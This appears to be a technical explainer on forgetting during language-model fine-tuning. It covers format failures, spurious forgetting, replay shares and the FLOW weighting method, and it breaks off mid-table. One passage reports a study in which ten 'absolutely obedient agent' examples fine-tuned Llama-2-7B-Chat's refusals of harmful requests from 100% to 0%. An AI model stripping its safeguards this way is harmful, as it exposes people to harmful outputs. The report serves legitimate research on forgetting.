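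Fine-tuning on data other than hard mathematics also lowered arithmetic scores. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples about safety, its GSM8K score fell to 74.45%, a far greater loss than LIMO had caused, while its AIME score did not change. Combining the two sets had erratic effects. Qwen3-8B scored 93.48% on GSM8K after training on the combination, although the paper's text describes a fall of over 50% for this model. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B scored 46.47%, although it had scored at least 84% after training on either set alone. It still solved 84.4% of MATH500, which it could hardly have done if it had really lost grade-school arithmetic.

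## Lower scores that are not lost abilities

A grading program usually compares only the final answer with the correct one, so a model can lose points by writing its answer in an unexpected form or by running out of tokens before giving it. This may have happened to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on GSM8K after its combined training on LIMO and STAR-1. Klear-Reasoner-8B, an open model trained with SFT and then RLVR, looks like another case. Xu and colleagues list its scores after each stage (the AIME figures come from the model's developers).

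| Test | Form of answer | After SFT | After RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Whole number | 70.1 | 75.6 | +5.5 |
| MATH500 | Number or expression | 94.8 | 95.7 | +0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Option letter | 62.12 | 44.76 | −17.36 |
| R-Bench (graduate-level, many subjects) | Option letter | 57.04 | 46.36 | −10.68 |
| MMLU-Pro-STEM | Option letter | 79.90 | 59.80 | −20.10 |
| CMMLU, science subjects | Option letter | 81.80 | 63.90 | −17.90 |

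The fall on MMLU-Pro-STEM is about 26 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Xu and colleagues think the model lost the habit of answering with an option letter, because they saw a similar failure in one of their own RLVR runs. That run used a set of mathematics problems whose answers were all numbers. The model became much worse at giving an option letter when told to, and its scores on GPQA-Diamond, R-Bench and MMLU-Pro-STEM dropped. Such training never rewards a letter, so a model can lose the habit without being penalized. Their final RLVR recipe also rewarded correct option letters, and with it the Logics-STEM model's score rose slightly on GPQA-Diamond (from 72.70% to 74.31%) and stayed level on MMLU-Pro-STEM.

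The explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues inferred it from their own run and do not report inspecting Klear's answers. The scores alone can't confirm it. The four tests with lower scores are all multiple-choice, but they are also mostly about science, so a model that had forgotten some science would score much the same. A shortage of tokens is an unlikely cause, since doubling the token limit raised the MMLU-Pro-STEM score only to 60.16%.

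Counting the answers without a valid option letter would largely show whether this explanation is right. If Klear's readable answers were still as accurate as before, the lower scores would require about 25% of its answers to be unreadable on MMLU-Pro-STEM, 28% on GPQA-Diamond, 22% on CMMLU and 19% on R-Bench. A person or another model could then match each unreadable answer to the text of the options, so that "9.8 m/s²" counts as C if that is the text of option C. A return to about 80% would confirm the explanation. If nearly every answer already contained a valid letter, the explanation would be wrong.

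The mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro could provide another check. Klear improved on every open-answer mathematics test that Xu and colleagues list, so a large drop on multiple-choice mathematics would suggest that the answer format caused the drop, rather than lost knowledge.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge intact. The paper describes performance as the sum of that knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task. Multiplying the two might describe the idea better than adding them, since a model with all the knowledge and no alignment would score zero.

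Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. The share of harmful requests it resisted in a standard safety test fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for another ten epochs on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the share returned to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that ten examples could hardly have erased the effect of safety training that typically uses over 100,000. But refusal is an unusually simple behavior, because much the same reply suits every harmful request. Ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch, so a quick recovery is weak evidence that any effect of the original safety training had survived.

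A second experiment avoids this problem by using facts that a model can't work out from other examples. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as birthday, university and employer. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0). They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had no information about (Task 1). Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

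To find out whether the model still retained the facts, the researchers took copies saved at different points during Task 1, trained each for one epoch on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and even the copy from the end of Task 1 scored 96%. The real loss was therefore about 4 points, although the score had fallen by 80 or more.

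This is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but the recovery took half of a large dataset rather than ten examples. Zheng and colleagues point to TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks that includes mathematics and code, for recovery without the old data. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these tasks in order, its accuracy on some earlier tasks dropped, occasionally to zero, then rebounded during training on later ones.

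In the experiment with invented people, the gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions at the start of Task 1, the same conflict as in the two-weight toy model. The first 150 steps moved the weights within nearly the same space of directions as learning Task 0 had, so they mostly undid what the model had learned about how to answer Task 0 questions. Later steps moved the weights in a largely different space, especially in the layers nearest the input. Freezing some of those layers raised the final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%.

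Including old questions in the Task 1 training worked better. Keeping 20% of them gave 77% accuracy on Task 0, and keeping 50% gave 81%. If the old questions had mainly refreshed individual facts, keeping 50% should have helped much more than keeping 20%. The small difference suggests that they mainly preserved the model's way of answering.

These results apply less directly to reasoning because a model either stores a birthday or doesn't, while its arithmetic can deteriorate gradually, with slightly more errors per step. Qwen2.5-3B was following the task when it kept repeating the same wrong sum, so retraining isn't needed to show that its problem went beyond format. Brief retraining might still show whether the skill was recoverable.

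### Which questions go from right to wrong

Harmon and colleagues looked for forgetting in models that developers had released for general use, instead of training their own. If F is the share of questions that go from right to wrong on a multiple-choice test with k options, they correct it for lucky guesses as follows:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right),$$

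where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training. A model that guesses among four options gets one question right for every three it gets wrong. If it scores 80%, its 20% of wrong answers therefore imply lucky guesses on another 6.7% of questions. Suppose its score then falls to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, so that F is 10%. Multiplying 6.7% by the new error rate of 30% gives 2%, which leaves 8% as forgetting. (The paper's text gives "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from the formula.)

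The correction may be too small because it assumes that a question the model guessed on before training is no more likely than any other to go wrong afterward. If the model still has to guess on those questions, it will get 75% of them wrong, and luck would account for 5 of the 10 points instead of 2. But models often give the same answer each time, even when it is a guess, which would make chance changes rarer. As a check, Harmon and colleagues counted only the questions on which two runs of a model agree, both before and after training, and got similar results.

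The table shows their overall corrected figures for reasoning training, as percentages of questions. They call forgetting low if it is under 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high if it is over 20%.

| Model | Type of training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | From a base model | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | From a base model | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | From a base model | 9.3 | 15.4 |
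| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | From a base model | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| s1.1-7B | Instruction-tuned, little data | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| s1.1-32B | Instruction-tuned, little data | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| LIMO-32B | Instruction-tuned, little data | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Instruction-tuned, much data | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Instruction-tuned, much data | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2-8B | Instruction-tuned, much data | 28.8 | 4.2 |

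Most of these models gained more than they lost, and most lost little basic mathematics. In the multiple-choice mathematics category, QwQ-32B and the two distilled DeepSeek models went from right to wrong on 1.5% to 3.3% of questions and from wrong to right on 22.5% to 35%. Some of their largest losses, 16% to 29%, were in the "culture" category. It contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so these losses are weak evidence of a decline in cultural knowledge in general.

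Training on LIMO had a very different effect here than in the *MetaGDPO* experiments, where the same kind of training made Qwen3-8B worse at both grade-school and competition mathematics. Harmon and colleagues' model started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On open-answer mathematics tests, including MATH500 and AIME, it lost 1.1% of questions and gained 32.6%. The difference in size may matter, but the starting point does too, because Qwen3-8B could already reason at length before training on LIMO and so had less to gain from the long solutions and more ability to lose.

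### Why ordinary training seems to forget less

Continual-learning studies typically train a model on one narrow task after another, whereas many developers of general-purpose models train on broad mixtures. Harmon and colleagues' comparison suggests that this difference matters, since reasoning models trained on one or two subjects forgot more than those trained on mixed data. Forgetting did not differ systematically between SFT and RL. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the mixture because the finished models differed in many other ways. Developers also tend to release their better models, so a survey of released models probably misses the runs that went badly wrong.

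Counting forgetting question by question doesn't explain the low figures. Before the correction for guessing, this method always shows at least as much forgetting as comparing average scores does. In Qwen2.5's code-specialized models, it showed moderate forgetting in some cases where forgetting had appeared low.

The code-specialized base models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when Harmon and colleagues tested them with a plain instruction, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples to show the format. With the plain instruction, a model might answer a question about an American president and then add a block of code with the answer somewhere inside it.

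Some of the high figures in the table also reflect answer format. Harmon and colleagues found that when the options were numbers, one family of code-reasoning models answered with the number instead of the letter. Xu and colleagues suspect that Klear does the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. It also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the other models.

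OpenMath2-8B, a model trained on mathematics, shows a similar pattern within a single subject. On multiple-choice mathematics it lost 17.1% of the questions, more than half of its starting score of 30.5%, and gained only 6.9%. On open-answer mathematics, which is mostly harder, it lost 1.9% and gained 14.6%. Its listed starting scores are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model, whose prompt included solved examples, whereas the trained model's prompt presumably included only an instruction about the format. A model that had lost half of its basic mathematical ability would be unlikely to improve at competition problems.

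An early version of the paper warned that the results were "highly dependent on the extraction method used". The final version therefore adds a check in which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processes the end of each response and identifies the answer. This made Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct less of an outlier but left the overall trends unchanged, so answers that a simple program can't extract do not explain all the forgetting. The judging model is also given the correct answer, which could lead it to mark too many responses correct. It could also miss answers that appear before the part of the response it receives.

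A fine-tuned model that responds with a paragraph of Python when asked for an option letter is worse than before, even if it can still solve the problem. But the remedy for a format failure is different from the remedy for a lost ability. A few multiple-choice questions in the training data may restore the format, while lost arithmetic may need practice in arithmetic.

### Testing an apparent loss

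The easiest test is to rescore saved answers with a more lenient parser (the program that extracts the final answer). It should accept an option's text as well as its letter, and an answer outside the expected box or line. The same parser should also rescore the starting model's answers, because leniency can raise both models' scores. It also helps to report the share of unreadable answers separately. A score below chance, like that of Flan-T5-Base after training on equations, is a strong sign of a format problem.

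The share of answers that reached the token limit is the next thing to check, because raising the limit can't add more points than that share. If only 1% of answers were cut off, a 10-point fall must have another cause. This check matters most for models trained on long solutions. A tight limit can also create an apparent gain. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems, RLVR seemed to raise Klear's score from 32.06% to 48.81%. When Xu and colleagues doubled the token limit, the model scored 52.31% before RLVR and 50.25% after it. RLVR had apparently taught the model to finish sooner without helping it solve more problems.

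A comparison of pass@k shows whether a model can still reach correct answers that it now gives less often. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

When a model's average accuracy on a problem falls from 60% to 20%, its pass@16 falls only from almost 100% to 97%. That pattern means the model has become less reliable but can still solve the problem. If pass@16 also falls sharply, the model may have lost the ability, or it may be failing in the same way every time.

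Klear's results show why the parser has to be checked before concluding that a model has lost an ability. The share of GPQA-Diamond questions that Klear answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts fell from 90.91% to 77.78%, or from 180 questions to 154. If it had left out the letter at random in 28% of its answers, at least one of the 16 attempts would almost always have been readable, and the share would have barely changed. But a model that always writes the number instead of the letter when the options are numbers would be marked wrong on all 16 attempts at those questions, even though it knew the answers.

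Multiple-choice tests also make a high pass@k almost meaningless, because someone guessing at random among four options would get 99% of questions right at least once in 16 attempts. Open-answer questions avoid this problem because a lucky guess is much less likely.

If the loss remains, brief retraining on unrelated data can show whether the ability survives. The new examples should use the format of the failed test but contain none of the knowledge or skill in question. For Klear, they could be a few hundred multiple-choice questions about history and law, each with an answer that ends in an option letter. If its science scores then recovered, that would suggest the model had kept its knowledge of science, because the new examples could not have taught it any. Retraining on arithmetic to test for lost arithmetic would be less informative, because the model might relearn it. Adding a few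 solved examples to the prompt is an even milder test, since it leaves the weights unchanged.

The starting model needs the same retraining as a control, because practice with the format might raise its score too. If the fine-tuned model's score doesn't recover, the result is harder to interpret, because retraining can itself lower scores, as training on the STAR-1 safety examples lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score.

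## How much earlier data is enough

Zheng and colleagues restored a model's lost refusals with only ten examples, so mixing a little earlier data into the training might prevent such losses. This method, called replay, is the most widely adopted defense against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). Replay takes up training time, so developers want to know how small a share of earlier data is enough. Xu and colleagues varied the share while training a strong reasoning model on hard questions, and Reynolds varied it while training a very small model on school algebra.

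### Training Logics-STEM on its own mistakes

After the first round of training on 2.2 million examples, Xu and colleagues gave the Logics-STEM student model a second round aimed at its weaknesses. They tested it on benchmarks including AIME 2025, MATH500 and MMLU, and collected the questions it got wrong. For each of these, they retrieved the 30 most similar documents from a private library of papers, textbooks and technical reports. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote two new questions with worked answers from each document and answered each question a second time. If the two answers disagreed, the team chose an answer by majority vote over further attempts and kept the question as a hard example. They also used the length of the reasoning to identify difficult questions.

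The second round used 34,000 of these synthetic examples, either alone or with 10,000 or 30,000 examples from the first round. Replay therefore made up 0%, 23% or 47% of the mix. All scores below come from tests with twice the usual limit on answer length.

| Benchmark | Before | No replay | 10,000 replayed | 30,000 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.42 | 88.75 | 90.83 | 91.88 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.62 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 85.62 |
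| BeyondAIME | 61.25 | 59.69 | 62.06 | 62.69 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 71.46 | 71.04 | 72.08 | 73.33 |
| MATH500 | 98.85 | 97.00 | 97.35 | 97.40 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.11 | 70.96 | 72.19 | 73.33 |

Without replay, the model got worse on all six tests. Adding 10,000 earlier examples recovered 86% of the average loss. With 30,000, the model matched its starting score on AIME 2025 and beat it on four other tests. On MATH500, the easiest of the six, even the largest amount of replay recovered only 0.4 of the 1.85 points lost.

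Most of these differences are tiny. The fall on AIME 2025 is three quarters of a question, and the fall on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions out of 198. The consistency is more impressive, because the three runs finish in the same order on all six tests. If the scores were independent, that particular order would come up on every test by chance about once in 47,000 tries. But the scores come from only three training runs, and luck in one run can raise all its scores at once. If luck moved all six scores together, the same order would come up one time in six. Repeating each run a few times would show which figure is closer to the truth.

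On MATH500, wrong answers rose from 23 out of 2,000 to 60 without replay and to 52 with the most replay. The rise to 60 is about two standard errors on the cautious estimate, and the rise to 52 is slightly less. The starting score of 98.85%, measured with a higher token limit, may also be slightly high by chance, since the same model scored 97.50% with the usual limit. Some of the improvement from the higher limit is probably real, because the version of the student that started from Qwen3-8B-Base improved by a similar amount. But if the true starting score was about 98%, there was much less lost accuracy for replay to recover.

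If the loss is real, it may have persisted because the replayed data contained few easy questions. The sampling rule for the first round strongly favored questions with long answers, so a random sample of that data would have given the model more practice at hard problems and little at the kind in MATH500. Replaying 30,000 questions with short answers would test this. The model also had almost no room to improve on MATH500, so nearly any disturbance would lower its score there.

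Adding replay also made the training longer. Each run made three passes through its data with 64 examples per step, or about 1,600 steps without replay and 3,000 with the most replay. A much larger run suggests that the extra steps did not contribute to the recovery. Xu and colleagues trained the same student on 150,000 synthetic and 150,000 earlier examples, for about 14,000 steps. The student averaged 80.6% over the six tests, compared with 80.7% in the run with 30,000 replayed examples, and scored 97.75% on MATH500. The comparison is imperfect because the additional synthetic examples came from documents less closely related to the model's mistakes.

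### Cutting the share to one sixteenth

Reynolds tested much smaller shares of earlier data on Flan-T5-Base, which has 250 million parameters. This model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another had collapsed after training on equations. Every mixed run used all the equations and added sentence pairs in a fixed proportion.

| Share of sentence pairs | Accuracy on sentence pairs | Accuracy on equations |
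|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0% | 3.1% |
| 0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| 6.2% | 83.8% | 11.7% |
| 12.5% | 84.5% | 11.7% |
| 25% | 85.6% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 86.9% | 1.6% |

When the training data contained no sentence pairs, accuracy on them fell below 40% within the first 1,000 of about 4,600 steps. Making sentence pairs one sixteenth of the data prevented this collapse completely, and raising their share to one half improved accuracy on them by only another 2.4 points. Including the pairs lowered algebra accuracy by at most 0.3 points, less than one standard error on 10,000 test equations.

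A small share of a long run can still be a lot of data. The run with the smallest share of sentence pairs made three passes through nearly 400,000 equations, with one pair for every 15 equations. It therefore included about 78,500 pairs, a fifth of the whole sentence-pair dataset. The experiment does not show that a few hundred pairs would have been enough.

The sentence pairs in the mixed runs trained the model directly on the skill being measured, and every mixed run beat the starting score of 81.0%, so the pairs improved the skill as well as preserving it. A developer usually wants to preserve many skills, most of which will not appear in the replayed data. Reynolds could have learned about those skills by testing the models on a third task that neither dataset covered, such as summarization.

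Much of the collapse probably came from losing the answer format, and an occasional sentence pair would be enough to preserve that. Scoring each model by which of the three labels it assigns the highest probability would remove the format problem and show how much understanding the model had lost. Preserving arithmetic might take a larger share of earlier data.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how much replay slows learning of the new task. Accuracy on equations stayed near 12% whatever the mixture, perhaps because the model was too small to do better. A related model with 780 million weights reached 90.8% after training on about five times as many equations. A large share of unrelated data could noticeably slow learning in a model with that much room to improve. Reynolds lists the model's size, the use of only two tasks and the single run per mixture among the limitations.

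### Why a small share can be enough

A model that already answers a question well has a low loss on it, so replaying that question barely changes the weights at first. As training on new material makes the old answer less probable, the gradient from the replayed question grows and pushes back. With a share ρ of old data, the average gradient is

$$g = (1-\rho)\, g_{\text{new}} + \rho\, g_{\text{old}}.$$

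Even a small share of old data can therefore stop the drift once g_old is large enough, but with a smaller share, the model drifts further before it stops.

In the two-weight toy model, training on the new example alone lowers the output on the old example from 1.8 to 0.9, where it stays, although the correct output is 2. If the old example instead supplies one sixteenth of every gradient step, with the same learning rate of 0.5, the output on the old example drops to 1.10 by the fourth step, then slowly climbs, passing 1.8 at step 57 and continuing toward 2. With a share of one half, it never drops below 1.66 and is back above 1.8 by step nine. Both shares eventually lead to the same weights, but if training stopped after ten steps, the smaller share would seem to have failed.

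This works because one pair of weights fits both examples exactly. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models with little room left to learn. They trained models with 6 million weights mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English, but one that had seen 17,000 could learn Spanish only by losing some English. To limit forgetting, the researchers penalized changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. For the second model, a stronger penalty meant it learned less Spanish. More replay would not remove that kind of conflict either, because the model would keep more English but learn less Spanish.

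### Replay shares in larger models

The most systematic study is by Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, mixing in 0% to 5% of the general web text on which the models had first trained. Across 1,500 runs, they measured how much the loss on general text rose. A single formula fits the results:

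$$\text{rise in loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights and p the share of general text. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with the size of the model. The constant B measures how effective replay is, since adding a share p of general text has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

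One of the 12 is the DeepMind mathematics collection, from which Reynolds also took the equations. Its constants are A = 389, B = 9,135, α = 0.74, β = 0.44 and E = 0.06. For 30 million tokens of such problems, the formula gives these rises in loss:

| Share of general text | 41 million weights | 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

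At a 1% share, almost all of the rise that remains for the larger model is the constant 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute this constant to the learning rate, because even further training on only general text would undo some of the benefit of the slow final phase of the original training. Replay helps far less with text that resembles the general web. For Wikipedia, B is only 287, and a 1% share roughly halves the part of the rise that replay can affect, but that part is already small.

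These results support the rule of thumb that 1% is enough, but only for preserving the loss on general text. A model can keep that loss low and still get worse at arithmetic, because arithmetic makes up very little of the web. The formula for the mathematics collection also has an average error of 0.71% of the total loss. On a loss of 3, that would be about 0.02, which is too large to distinguish a 1% share from a 5% share in the larger model.

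The variety of the earlier data matters as well as its share. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs with a 1% share of general text, the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens of that text when it reached its best fine-tuning score. But when they limited the supply of general text and fine-tuned for a long time, the model trained on the same passages so often that it overfitted them, and forgetting increased. A developer who replays the same few hundred easy problems over a long run may see the same overfitting and forgetting.

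Small shares of earlier data have also reduced forgetting in models closer in size to Logics-STEM. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B on the eight TRACE tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples each. Without replay, accuracy fell by an average of 10.85 points per task by the end of the sequence. Replaying 1%, or 50 earlier examples per stage, cut the fall to 3.37 points. About two thirds of the improvement in final scores came from one task, classifying central-bank statements, which ended at 28.81% without replay and 70.31% with it. On each of the two numerical reasoning tasks, the final scores with and without replay were within 4 points of each other. Those tasks came late in the sequence, so performance on them had less time to deteriorate, and the result is weak evidence about how much replay is needed to preserve reasoning.

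The choice of answers mattered too. When Chen and colleagues replaced the dataset's old answers with high-scoring answers from the model itself, the average fall shrank to 1.97 points. The model already finds its own answers probable, so training on them doesn't also push it toward someone else's style. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising the share of such answers from 1% to 10% cut the fall from 2.29 points to 0.65. Replaying low-scoring answers did more harm than using the old ones. (*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) also reports less forgetting when a model replays its earlier successes.)

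The share of earlier data a model needs depends on how much the new training changes it. In the experiments of *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Qwen3.5-9B-Base first trained on 579 of its own correct solutions, about eight times each, and then on everyday instructions or puzzles. In runs with replay, two of every 32 examples in the second stage, or 6.25%, were the earlier solutions. After a gentle stage of 60 steps without replay, this model lost 13.1 points more on competition mathematics than a model that had seen each solution only once. Replay reduced the difference to 1.1 points. Two harsher stages had only 20 steps but three times the learning rate. The model scored 95.4% before these stages. After training on instructions, it scored 91.5% with replay and 59.3% without. After training on puzzles whose answers contained no reasoning, it scored 55.8% with replay and 22.5% without. The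 same share thus prevented nearly all of the loss from the instructions but less than half of the loss from the puzzles.

Even large shares of replayed text have left substantial forgetting when the text was a poor match for the model's original training data. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on small writing tasks, such as producing headlines. They replayed open web text because the models' real training data is not public. The scores below are averages over seven training runs for each task and all four model sizes. General ability is the average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of coding and instruction following.

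| Web texts per new example | Share of replay | Loss of general ability | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Going from equal parts to seven parts web text quadrupled the amount of training and hardly helped. Ordinary web pages contain few instructions, so adding more of them may do little to preserve instruction following. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on substitute web text increased forgetting in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perhaps because the model had to learn that text too. Developers of fully open models can avoid this problem. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the starting model's original training data with text that the unmodified model had generated.

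The two largest studies also differ on how model size affects forgetting. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, larger models forget less. In Riemer and colleagues' runs without replay, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost 9.3 points and the 14-billion-weight model lost 20.9. The larger model started with a higher score, but it also lost a larger proportion of that score. A share of earlier data that is enough for a small model may therefore be too low for a large one.

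### What a larger share costs

Kotha and Liang (2026) point out in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that adding replay to a fixed amount of new data multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the replayed share of the training data. A share of 6.25% adds about 7% more steps, 50% doubles them and 75% quadruples them. If the number of training steps is fixed instead, each replayed example takes the place of a new one, so a share of 50% halves the new data.

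*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports a small example of that second arrangement, which is the harder test of replay. Replacing 59 new examples with earlier ones cut the share of initially correct answers that the model forgot from 3.68% to 2.26%, but it also reduced the gain on the new task from 1.17 points to 0.98. When the model generated the replay examples from its own list of tasks, forgetting fell to 2.03% and the gain fell to 0.49 points. Gains this small could easily differ by chance, but they shrank as expected from the arithmetic.

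Replay can also improve the new skill when new data is scarce. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, and kept the total number of steps constant by shortening the earlier training. With the best share of general web text mixed in, the mathematics data was as effective as 1.49 times as much mathematics data without replay. For code, the figure was 1.09, and code tolerated less replay before performance declined. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, and mixing in general instructions raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, from 32.86%. Replay may help partly because it keeps a model from overfitting a small dataset. Logics-STEM's 34,000 synthetic examples were also few compared with its first training data, which may be why its competition scores rose with replay instead of falling.

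Too much replay can hurt performance. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that heavy replay improved performance on earlier language tasks but severely interfered with code generation, where a small error can break a whole program.

The share also depends on whether a developer counts examples or tokens, and the difference is large when the new data consists of long worked solutions. Suppose that 10% of the examples are easy problems with 500-token answers and the rest are hard problems with 10,000-token answers. The easy problems then supply only 0.55% of the tokens, so they may have very little influence on the weights. To give them 10% of the tokens, the developer would have to make them about 69% of the examples, or else weight their tokens more heavily in the loss.

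## Giving easy examples more weight when the earlier data is missing

Replay needs earlier data, but many developers who publish a model's weights do not publish its training data. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie et al., 2025) proposes a defense called FLOW that needs only the starting model and the new examples. Before training, the developer measures the starting model's loss on each new example. During training, the developer multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, which is larger for examples where the starting loss was low.

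An example is "easy" here if the starting model assigns a high probability to its answer, however hard the question is. A grade-school problem whose solution is in an unfamiliar style can have a higher loss than a competition problem solved in the model's own style.

### The weighting rule

Let f_i be the starting model's loss on example i, and π_i the weight of that example, with all the weights adding up to 1. Sanyal and colleagues choose the weights that minimize

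$$g(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i f_i + \tau \sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i.$$

The first sum is smallest when all the weight goes to the easiest example. The second is smallest when every example has the same weight. The temperature τ sets the balance between them. To find the minimum, add a term λ(Σπ_i − 1) that holds the total at 1 and set the derivative for each weight to zero:

$$f_i + \tau(1 + \log \pi_i) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}.$$

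Sanyal and colleagues set τ to the median loss, so doubling every loss would leave the weights unchanged. For losses of 0.5, 1 and 2, τ is therefore 1. The three exponentials are 0.607, 0.368 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum, 1.110, gives the weights in the third column below.

| Loss | τ = 0.25 | τ = 1 (the median) | τ = 10 | Opposite rule, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 54.7% | 35.6% | 14.0% |
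| 1 | 11.9% | 33.1% | 33.8% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 12.2% | 30.6% | 62.9% |

A low temperature nearly discards the hard examples, and a high one comes close to ordinary training. The last column reverses the sign in the exponent, which gives more weight to the examples the model currently gets most wrong. One form of distributionally robust optimization uses this rule to protect a model against its worst cases. Sanyal and colleagues expect such weights to make forgetting worse. Keeping only the longest answers, as the Logics-STEM developers considered doing, would also shift training toward high-loss examples, though more crudely, if long answers have high losses.

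### Why the weights limit drift

High-loss examples tend to produce large gradients. If gradient size grows with the square root of the loss, as it does for squared error, the hardest of the three examples accounts for 45% of the combined gradient size under equal weights and 19% under FLOW. At first, the benefit comes mostly from giving the hard examples less weight, because the easy ones have small gradients whatever their weight. If the model then starts to drift, the loss on the easy examples rises and their gradients counteract the drift, much as replayed examples would.

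The paper's theory covers a linear model. One set of weights fits the old task exactly, another fits the new task exactly, and e is the difference between them. The starting model's error on a new input x is e·x, so FLOW gives the least weight to the inputs that carry the most information about how the tasks differ. In the simplest case, the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and τ is the median loss. At the learning rates the paper compares, ordinary training then closes the whole gap between the two sets of weights in one step, while FLOW closes about 19% of the remaining gap per step and leaves 13% of the original gap after ten steps.

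The gap eventually closes, because the new weights fit every new example exactly, however much that example counts in the loss. FLOW slows forgetting in this model, so its protection depends on stopping training in time. Sanyal and colleagues prove that with the best temperature and stopping point, FLOW's total error on both tasks is no higher than that of the best average of the old and new weights. That average has a lower total error than either the starting model or the fully trained one.

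The proof assumes unlimited noise-free data, normally distributed inputs and a particular pattern of correlation between them. Finding the best settings would also require information about the old task's inputs, which the developer is assumed not to have, so in practice the median is a rule of thumb.

### Results on language models

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, for two epochs on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 mathematics examples that a language model helped to generate from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. They used GSM8K as the target task and measured how well the models kept their other abilities on commonsense reasoning (an average of six tests), MMLU, and MBPP, a test of basic Python programming. They compared their method with LoRA, averaging the weights from before and after training, and a penalty on the squared distance from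 the starting weights.

| Model | Method | Commonsense | MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Before training | 57.23 | 49.59 | 28.40 | 24.49 |
| | Standard fine-tuning | 55.07 | 45.59 | 16.80 | 63.38 |
| | Weight averaging | 57.28 | 50.13 | 25.60 | 53.30 |
| | LoRA | 55.67 | 44.28 | 25.80 | 60.43 |
| | Distance penalty | 57.01 | 48.43 | 24.80 | 62.85 |
| | FLOW | 57.59 | 49.31 | 26.80 | 62.55 |
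| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 54.48 | 54.34 | 38.00 | 26.01 |
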